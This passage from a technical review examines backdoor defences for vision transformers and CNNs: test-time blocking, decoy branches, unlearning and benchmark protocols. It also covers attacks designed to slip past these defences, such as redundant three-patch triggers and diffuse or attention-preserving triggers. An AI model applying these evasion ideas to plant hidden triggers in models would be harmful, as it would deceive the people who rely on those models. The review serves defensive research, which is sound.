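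Subramanya and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal. That description fits ViT-Base, but CaiT loses 11 points. CaiT also has the highest ASR of the three transformers after the defence, even though its heatmap locates the trigger best. Still, the defence corrects predictions as well as blocking the attacker's label. For ViT-Base, recovered accuracy rose from 21.4% to 66%, not far below the defended model's 73.2% on clean pictures from the same classes.

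Some of the lost accuracy is avoidable. When Subramanya and colleagues also covered the hottest area of each picture during training, ViT-Base's accuracy on clean pictures from the attacked classes rose from 73.2% to 76.4% with the defence switched on, and ASR fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. They also varied the black square from 10 × 10 to 70 × 70 pixels. ASR was lowest when the square matched the trigger's size, but almost every size was better than no defence, so a rough guess at the size is enough for a single compact trigger.

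### A decoy branch

A defender who controls the training can try to keep the model from learning the backdoor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small branch that runs from the input to the classifier alongside the main network. The branch is meant to absorb the backdoor during training, and the defender deletes the branch afterwards. The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know whether the training set contains poison. The attacker controls the dataset but not the training.

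The method relies on triggers being easier to learn than objects. A fixed trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so its gradients add up across a batch, while the gradients from varied ordinary images partly cancel. In experiments on CNNs, the small branch soon received a much stronger training signal from poisoned images than the main network did, over 20 times as strong for BadNets.

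During training, the model combines the predictions of the main network, P_o, and the decoy branch, P_h:

P = w_o P_o + w_h P_h, where w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h)) and w_h = 1 − w_o

E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. If the main network's entropy is 1.5 and the decoy's is 0.5, the main network gets a weight of 0.75. Giving more weight to the less certain branch gives the main network a chance to learn easy ordinary pictures that the decoy learned first, but it would also make the main network learn the poisoned ones. Four more loss terms therefore push the two branches towards different features and predictions and restrict the decoy to what it has already learned. For a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10, average ASR over five attacks was 90.8% without these terms and 0.5% with all four.

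For ViTs, the decoy is a transformer with half as many blocks as the main network. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained ViTs on ImageNet with BadNets poison:

| Model | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, with decoy | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 1% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 71.21 | 71.05 |
| ViT-S | 1% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 79.10 | 78.94 |
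| ViT-B | 1% | 97.02 | 1.26 | 81.90 | 81.82 |
| ViT-T | 10% | 97.89 | 0.76 | 71.08 | 69.82 |
| ViT-S | 10% | 98.12 | 0.61 | 78.99 | 78.89 |
| ViT-B | 10% | 97.27 | 0.08 | 81.55 | 81.79 |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack failed to plant a backdoor in ViT-T or ViT-S, so their low ASR with the decoy doesn't show whether the defence works. Zhu and colleagues therefore raised the rate to 10%, which means altering about 128,000 ImageNet pictures, far more than most attackers could insert into someone else's data. ViT-B at 1% is the most demanding of the useful tests, and the defence passes it, although ASR is higher there than at 10%. More poisoned images give the decoy more examples to learn from, so a defender should worry most about the lowest poisoning rate that still plants a backdoor.

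BadNets is also an easy trigger to absorb. With ViT-B at 10% poisoning, a one-block decoy reduced ASR to 2.69%, and three blocks did as well as six. Decoy size mattered much more in the CNN experiments against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the standard two blocks left an ASR of 1.33%, but one block left 81.71% and three left 80.41%. The smaller decoy was too weak to capture the warping pattern, while the larger one's predictions became so confident that the weighting rule sent the poisoned images back to the main network. The defence was not tested against WaNet on ViTs, so it is unclear whether the standard size would be right for them.

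### Unlearning the suspicious images

*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) also uses a small network that learns the trigger first, but as a gate instead of a branch. In the first stage, a shallow ViT learns to make confident predictions on poisoned images and uncertain ones on clean images. In the second, the defender fine-tunes the full ViT on images the shallow ViT is uncertain about and puts those it classifies confidently into a separate set for unlearning.

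Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Unlearning moves them along it:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ, x, y)

The gradient is with respect to the weights θ, and η is the step size. If x is an image of a truck with a trigger and y is the attacker's label "cat", this step makes the model less likely to predict "cat". This gives the full ViT some protection even if a few poisoned images have passed the gate, because the steps on similar images move the weights in the opposite direction.

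Li reports that the method works on three datasets, against 11 attacks and with several architectures. Poisoned images that the gate misses help to plant the backdoor, and clean images that it stops teach the model to avoid correct answers. An attacker would therefore want a trigger that the shallow ViT learns no faster than ordinary objects. Such a trigger would also be a problem for a decoy branch. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the defender must stop unlearning before it damages the rest of the model.

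### Spreading the trigger or hiding it from attention

A black square of 30 × 30 pixels covers less than 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, argue that patch triggers are easy to defeat because a defender can discard the patches that receive the most attention. Their trigger makes faint changes to about 40% of the pixels. On ViT-Base, it reached an ASR of 99.85% with 98.63% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an ASR of 95.13% with 98.29% clean accuracy on Imagenette.

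Test-time blocking should do little against such a trigger, since it leaves nearly all of the trigger in place. But these ASR figures come from undefended models, so they don't measure how well the attack evades a defence. Patch processing has a test for triggers that cover much of the image. Whether that test would catch this trigger depends on how well the trigger survives shuffling. A trigger that follows the content of each picture may survive less well than a fixed reflection.

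An attacker can also train the model to keep its attention maps normal, as the PASTA attack by Liu and colleagues does, which would leave little for a detector of abnormal attention to find. The heatmap in test-time blocking is harder to manipulate, because GradRollout combines attention with the gradient of the predicted class. A patch with ordinary attention can still have a large gradient if it determines the prediction. To evade this defence reliably, an attacker would have to control the heatmap itself, not only the attention.

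### Three patches when two are enough

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, tested an attack directly against both patch processing and test-time blocking. Their attacker edits the weights of a published ViT and uploads the altered copy, without any training data. The trigger consists of three separate patches, and the backdoor works if at least two of them are present. The results are for DeiT-Small on ImageNet:

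| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR with two patches | ASR with three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.88 | 98.30 | 100.00 |
| Patch processing | 76.07 | 93.14 | 100.00 |
| Test-time blocking | 78.58 | 14.38 | 98.82 |

Redundancy explains the results for test-time blocking. If the image contains two patches, covering either one turns the backdoor off, and the defence works about as well as it did for Subramanya and colleagues. If the image contains three, covering one leaves two, which is enough to activate the backdoor. In general, if any m of n patches activate the backdoor, the defender has to remove at least n − m + 1 of them, so a single black square can work only when n = m.

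Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation for patch processing, adding that the signal inside the model is stable once enough patches have activated it. This explains the three-patch result but not the two-patch result. Suppose each trial drops each patch independently with 10% probability. A trial then disables a one-patch trigger 10% of the time, the two-patch version 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, and the three-patch version only 2.8% of the time. The triggered prediction should therefore change more often with two patches than with one, so PatchDrop should detect the two-patch trigger more easily.

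The threshold may explain the failure. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so dropping patches probably changes the prediction for many clean images. The 90th percentile of these changes could then be higher than the number of changes in a triggered image. Testing the one-patch version of the backdoor with the same thresholds would show how much of the failure comes from redundancy and how much from the dataset.

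General-purpose defences did no better against this attack. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, left an ASR of 92.51% with two patches and 100% with three. Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing the trigger, identified the target class as "pencil sharpener" when it was "goldfish".

### Failures inside and outside the threat model

Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison data but can't edit weights. The version of patch processing that cleans a training set therefore shouldn't be faulted for missing weight edits, and it can't be used on a downloaded model, which comes with no training set. Decoy branches and unlearning don't apply for the same reason. Users of downloaded models have to inspect the model or its inputs instead. Karayalçin and colleagues try this by checking the weights, and *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a zero-shot detector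 for pre-trained vision encoders.

The excuse doesn't apply to patch processing at test time, which uses only changes in predictions, so it makes no difference whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights. An attacker could also use poisoned data to train a model to respond to any one of several patches. Doan and colleagues allow patch triggers of unknown type and do not limit their number, so this attacker would be within their threat model. The direct test would be to plant a redundant trigger by poisoning and then run the defence with its published thresholds.

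Test-time blocking assumes one small trigger of known size, and an attack with three patches violates that assumption. The defender could cover the hottest area of the heatmap, compute a new heatmap and cover the next area, but each round takes time and reduces clean accuracy, and the attacker can add another patch. Blocking therefore cannot, in principle, stop every patch attack, but it remains a useful partial defence against a single compact trigger.

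Decoy branches have faced attackers who know about them, but only on CNNs. Zhu and colleagues tried three such attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which optimised the poisoned images on a substitute model:

| Attacker's aim | ASR before the defence | ASR with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned images slow to learn | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| Stop the decoy from learning them | 99.84 | 0.01 |
| Make their features resemble those of clean images | 80.84 | 1.90 |

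The low ASR in these results may be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence, because Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that the optimised triggers transferred poorly to a newly trained model. The ASR before the defence appears to come from the substitute model on which the attacker had tuned the triggers. Training a fresh model without a decoy on the same poisoned images would settle the question. If the images also fail to plant a backdoor in that model, the low ASR is due to the weak attack. An attacker could also optimise the triggers over many random initialisations, so that they do not depend on one substitute model. The same experiment on ViTs would need a poisoning rate at which the backdoor takes hold.

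## Comparing backdoor defences under one protocol

Patch processing (Doan and colleagues), test-time blocking (Subramanya and colleagues) and decoy branches (Zhu and colleagues) were tested on different models, triggers and poisoning rates, so their published results can't be used to rank them. Under a shared protocol, every defence is tested on the same backdoored models and scored on the same measures. Whoever designs the protocol still has to choose a poisoning rate, the defender's resources and each defence's settings, and any of these choices can favour one method over another.

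### Three measures and three winners

A low ASR can mean that a defence removed the backdoor or that it ruined the model, and clean accuracy shows which. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the defended model classifies correctly. Each triggered image gets the attacker's label, its true label or another wrong label, so ASR and recovered accuracy can't add up to more than 100%.

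Suppose three defences try to repair the same ten-class model, in which the trigger produces the label "cat". The tester uses 100 clean images and 100 triggered images from the other nine classes:

| | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Defence A | 91 | 12 | 60 | 28 |
| Defence B | 70 | 1 | 55 | 44 |
| Defence C | 86 | 8 | 80 | 12 |

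A has the highest clean accuracy, B the lowest ASR and C the highest recovered accuracy. If the label "cat" opens a locked door, B's lower ASR may matter more than its many ordinary mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, the tester can weight clean and recovered accuracy by the shares of clean and triggered images, as with robust accuracy earlier. B is then never the best choice, and C beats A when more than 20% of the images carry the trigger. A fourth defence that made the model label every image "dog" would have 10% clean accuracy, 11% recovered accuracy and an ASR of zero, so it would rank first on ASR alone.

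Many papers don't report enough to rule this out. In their review, Abad and colleagues found an ASR for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because some of the defences only detect backdoors and need other metrics.

Their own experiments on ImageNet show how misleading ASR can be for a ruined model. The figures are averages over several runs:

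| Defence | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ABL | 20% | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| NAD | 0.5% | 0.1 | 42.9 |
| Reback | None | 0.1 | 62.5 |
| Metasift | 20% | 70.8 | 1.4 |

ABL (anti-backdoor learning) destroyed the model at both rates, although it looks perfect at one and useless at the other. A model that gives every ImageNet picture the same label has a clean accuracy of 0.1%, because the test set has 1,000 equally common classes. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's and zero otherwise. The averages of 42.9% and 62.5% fit this explanation, since they equal three runs in seven and five in eight. Reback even has a high ASR without any poisoned data.

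### What BackdoorBench fixes

The best-known shared protocol is *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which calls recovered accuracy "robust accuracy" (R-Acc). Its first version ran each of eight attacks against nine defences, and once with no defence, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Across four datasets and five CNNs, this made 8,000 combinations. The shared code covers every step from preparing the data to scoring the results, so two defences can start from the same backdoored model.

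On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ASR and recovered accuracy usually added up to nearly 100%, so blocking the attacker's label mostly restored the true one. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the sum was often much lower. Wu and colleagues think this is because the true label is harder to recover among many classes. The models' ordinary errors probably also account for much of the gap. Their PreAct-ResNet18 classified only 57% of clean TinyImageNet images correctly before any attack, so it would still mislabel many triggered images even if the trigger were removed perfectly. It is therefore fairer to compare recovered accuracy with the same model's clean accuracy on the same classes.

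That low clean accuracy results from the protocol, in which Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch with a basic recipe and no augmentation. On CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% and EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%. BadNets, WaNet and two other attacks also failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Identical settings suit some architectures much better than others, as they did in the comparisons of adversarial robustness.

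The extended version, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports 11,492 evaluations over five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets, which is less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations. Two defences can be compared directly in the settings where both were run, but their overall averages may cover different attacks. Yu et al. (2024) object more broadly that backdoor benchmarks mostly cover one domain, such as images, while attacks have spread to text and audio.

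### CNN defences on a ViT

BackdoorBench also distributes backdoored ViT-B/16 models (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches). Karayalçin and colleagues looked for a trigger direction in these models. They base their remark that CNN defences are much less effective for ViTs on BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

Some of these defences depend on parts of a CNN, and Karayalçin and colleagues point out that they don't transfer directly to a ViT. Channel Lipschitzness pruning, for example, removes convolutional channels whose output is unusually sensitive to changes in their input. Pruning individual neurons is also poorly suited to ViTs, because a transformer can spread a feature across several activations. In the earlier two-activation example, the trigger's average effect was (3, 4). Setting the first activation to zero leaves the trigger's effect on the second unchanged and damages every other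 feature that uses the first.

The ViT models need checking for a working backdoor before anyone uses them to score a defence. Poisoning rates below 1% generally failed to plant a backdoor, and at 1% some models had an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 40% to 70%. With the low-frequency attack (LF), which adds a smooth pattern to the whole image, ASR was below 5% in every available ViT, so a defence that did nothing would appear to stop it.

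Training history can also make a ViT easier or harder to defend than a CNN. Backdoor studies usually fine-tune a clean, pre-trained ViT on the poisoned data, whereas the first BackdoorBench trained its CNNs from scratch. Zhu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning keeps ordinary knowledge separate from the backdoor from the start, because the model can already recognise objects before it is trained on the trigger. If so, a defence designed to separate the two is easier to apply successfully to the ViT. Measuring the effect of architecture would therefore require a CNN with comparable pre-training.

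### How 183 papers tested their defences

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers defences published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading AI and security conferences, plus two older defences that are popular baselines. About 80% of the papers provide source code. Most use three datasets, one to three types of model and at most five attacks. ResNets are the most common models.

Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. In their conclusion, they write that 73% were tested *only* on these two small datasets, a stronger claim than the one in their introduction, and they don't explain the difference. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. The newest of the five most common is SIG, which they date to 2021 but BackdoorBench cites from a 2019 paper.

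About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defence. Even so, when designers have run adaptive tests on their own defences against adversarial examples, the tests have often been too weak, so a high share is little reassurance.

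Only nine of the 183 papers measure how well the attack is hidden. Abad and colleagues distinguish between attacks hidden in the image, in the model's features and in its weights. WaNet is hard to see in an image but stands out in the features, while a variant of Blended is easy to see but hard to detect in the features. Adding five more attacks that are all hidden in the image would therefore add little breadth to a test.

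### One set of runs on three datasets

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16. The five attacks they tested were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a single adversarial perturbation that works on many images, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in one place and 15 in others, and its table lists 16. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

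No defence did well everywhere. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data before the final training, was the only one that scaled to ImageNet. There it held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 1% or less, with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80% depending on the architecture, similar to the undefended models. On CIFAR-100, however, it left clean accuracy at 9% to 13%. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, and NAD, which fine-tunes the model on clean images, were the best on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet, PDB failed to finish and NAD left the models unusable.

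The gap between architectures was largest for Trap and Replace (TR), a defence meant to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replace that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Without a defence, the average ASR over the five attacks was similar for the two models, at about 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved the clean accuracy of all three CNNs but lowered the ViT's.

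These results can't show that ViTs are harder to defend in general. The undefended ViT had 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72% to 79% for the CNNs, which suggests that the ViT had more pre-training. With Metasift on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 was the most usable of the four models. None of the five attacks adapts to the defence it faces, so an attacker who knew the defence might achieve a higher ASR than in these experiments.

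### More poison can help the defender

In the 2022 BackdoorBench runs, ASR after several defences fell sharply at the highest poisoning rates, although one would expect more poisoning to make a backdoor harder to remove. ABL, for instance, sets aside images that the model learns unusually quickly and then makes the model unlearn them. When Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack called LC, none of the 500 images it set aside was poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all 500 were at 10%.

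Wu and colleagues explain that a higher poisoning rate widens the difference between clean and poisoned images, which the defence exploits. Another cause may be specific to this test. A clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10% of the training set. A 10% poisoning rate therefore leaves no unaltered image of the target class in the training set. Results from this extreme case are weak evidence about ordinary poisoning.

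Using the same poisoning rate for every attack also favours some attacks over others. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest rate at which each attack exceeds 90% ASR: 7% for BadNets and Blended, 10% for WaNet and 0.05% for Narcissus. By these figures, a 1% rate is 20 times what Narcissus needs but only a seventh of what BadNets needs.

Their thresholds don't hold for every model. BadNets averaged 98.93% ASR on Abad and colleagues' undefended ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-100. If that average gives equal weight to the four poisoning rates they used (0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%), ASR must have been above 95% even at 0.5%. A tester should therefore measure the threshold on the model being tested, then run each defence just above that threshold and at higher rates.

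Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises, but their averages are hard to interpret. These are the CIFAR-100 results for ASR, with the range of clean accuracy over the same four rates. Spectral Signatures tries to filter out images with unusual features:

| Defence | ASR at 0.5% | At 1% | At 5% | At 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 62–65 |
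| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 61–65 |
| TR | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 48–55 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 47–58 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 9–13 |

Spectral Signatures and Metasift perform much worse at higher poisoning rates, whereas NAD and PDB seem to improve between 1% and 5%. That may only be because the average no longer includes Narcissus, an attack that NAD and PDB handle badly. Narcissus can poison at most one class, or 1% of CIFAR-100, so it presumably drops out at the higher rates. The BackdoorBench results are better evidence of how the poisoning rate affects a defence because they show each attack separately.

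### Attacks that never took hold

The decoy branch's tests on the two smaller ViTs at 1% poisoning were uninformative because the attack had already failed. The average ASRs that Abad and colleagues give for ViT-B/16 without any defence show how common this problem is:

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | AdvDoor | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96 | 99.96 | 54.36 | 2.84 | 0.17 |
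| CIFAR-100 | 98.93 | 99.46 | 45.50 | 95.76 | 47.19 |
| ImageNet | 79.85 | 90.78 | 47.91 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus planted no working backdoor on MNIST or ImageNet. A likely reason Narcissus failed on ImageNet is that clean-label attacks can poison only images from the target class, which makes up about 0.1% of the data. Abad and colleagues rightly leave such failed attacks out of parts of their comparison, because including them would lower every defence's average ASR and make weak defences look closer to strong ones.

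WaNet's results need more careful interpretation, because an average attack success rate (ASR) near 48% could mean that the backdoor works about half the time in every model, or that it works every time in about half the models and fails in the rest. In the second case, even if a defence removed every working backdoor, about half of its good results would come from models that needed no repair. Listing each model's ASR before and after the defence would show which case applies.

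### Clean images and other help

NAD, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse all fine-tune the model on clean images, and BackdoorBench gives them 5% of the training set for this (2,500 images on CIFAR-10). ABL gets the poisoned training set but no images known to be clean. Both kinds of defence appear in the same ranking, although a defender who has only clean images or only the poisoned training set can't choose freely between them.

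Many defences also need extra models, which may have to be trained from scratch, and some need examples of poisoned data. Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that people who download a model have clean images from its training set. They suggest assuming that these users have only similar images from another source.

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to group defences by what they require and include a plain baseline in each group. For example, a defender with 2,500 verified images and a trusted pre-trained ViT could discard the suspect model and fine-tune the trusted one. A complicated repair method is useful in that setting only if it produces a better model than this baseline does.

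### Default settings or equal tuning

Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic option, because a defender facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to choose better settings. They also admit that the defaults probably made several defences look less effective than they could be.

Designers choose a defence's default settings through earlier experiments, usually on small datasets and CNNs, so applying those defaults to a ViT on ImageNet tests whether the settings transfer as well as whether the method does. NAD's drop to 0.1% clean accuracy is probably due more to the settings than to the method, because fine-tuning on clean images doesn't normally destroy a model, but an unsuitable learning rate can. Any defender with a few clean test images would notice the damage and try again.

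Abad and colleagues measure how well a defence's settings transfer by averaging the distances between its ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR across datasets. If ASR is 0%, 30% and 90% on three datasets, the mean is 40%, the distances are 40, 10 and 50 points, and the score is 33.3. Lower scores mean more consistent results, but a defence that always leaves ASR at 95% would have a perfect score of zero. TR and I-BAU, another fine-tuning defence, score well although their clean accuracy on ImageNet is only about 12% to 15% and 1% to 2%, respectively.

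The alternative is to give every defence the same number of tuning attempts. This can also be unfair if the tester chooses the settings with the lowest ASR, because a real defender doesn't have the trigger and can't measure ASR. A fair version would tune each defence on what its user could observe, such as clean accuracy on verified images or the removal of a practice backdoor the defender planted. The tester would then fix the settings and run attacks not used for tuning. Abad and colleagues partly agree in their guidelines, which allow tuning if every defence gets equal effort. Reporting results with both default and tuned settings would show how much of a failure comes from the method itself.

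### Repeated runs and running time

Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times in one setting, BadNets on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. BackdoorBench's repeated runs also fluctuated, although the general trends across poisoning rates stayed the same. Neither result shows how much defence results vary between runs on ViTs.

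An average can hide this variation. Suppose a defence leaves ASR at 1% in nine runs and 95% in the tenth. The average is 10.4%, about the same as if every run left 10%, but one run in ten leaves the backdoor almost intact. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) and similar statistics. The standard deviation here is about 30 points, high enough to suggest a problem, but the interquartile range is zero. The worst run and the number of failed runs would be more useful to someone choosing a defence.

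The 2,798 successful runs took 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average. Running them all ten times would take more than four and a half years. Testing fewer defences several times may therefore be a better use of the same computing time than testing many once.

Only about 5% of the surveyed papers report running time. Three tested defences, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours in some experiments, and others ran out of memory. Leaving these runs blank in a results table favours slow defences, because the blanks tend to fall on large datasets, where the defences that finish also get their worst scores. Counting a timeout as a failure under a stated time limit avoids this bias, provided every defence runs on the same hardware.

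### What happens to a healthy model

A defender usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so the defence will often run on one that has none. Abad and colleagues included this case by setting the poisoning rate to zero. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy without attack or defence averages about 80% over the four architectures. With a defence it averaged:

| Defence | Clean accuracy on unpoisoned models |
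|---|---|
| ABL | 79.9 |
| PDB | 71.6 |
| NAD | 68.3 |
| TR | 55.3 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 |
| Metasift | 12.6 |

PDB and NAD, the two best defences on this dataset, lower the scores of healthy models by about 8 and 12 points. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, applying either defence to a large collection degrades 99 healthy models for each backdoor removed. Running a detector first would avoid most of this damage, but only if it rarely flags healthy models.

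The review's detection experiment doesn't measure how often detectors wrongly flag clean models. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and counted how many Neural Cleanse and two other detectors identified. They don't describe testing any clean models, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored ten out of ten.
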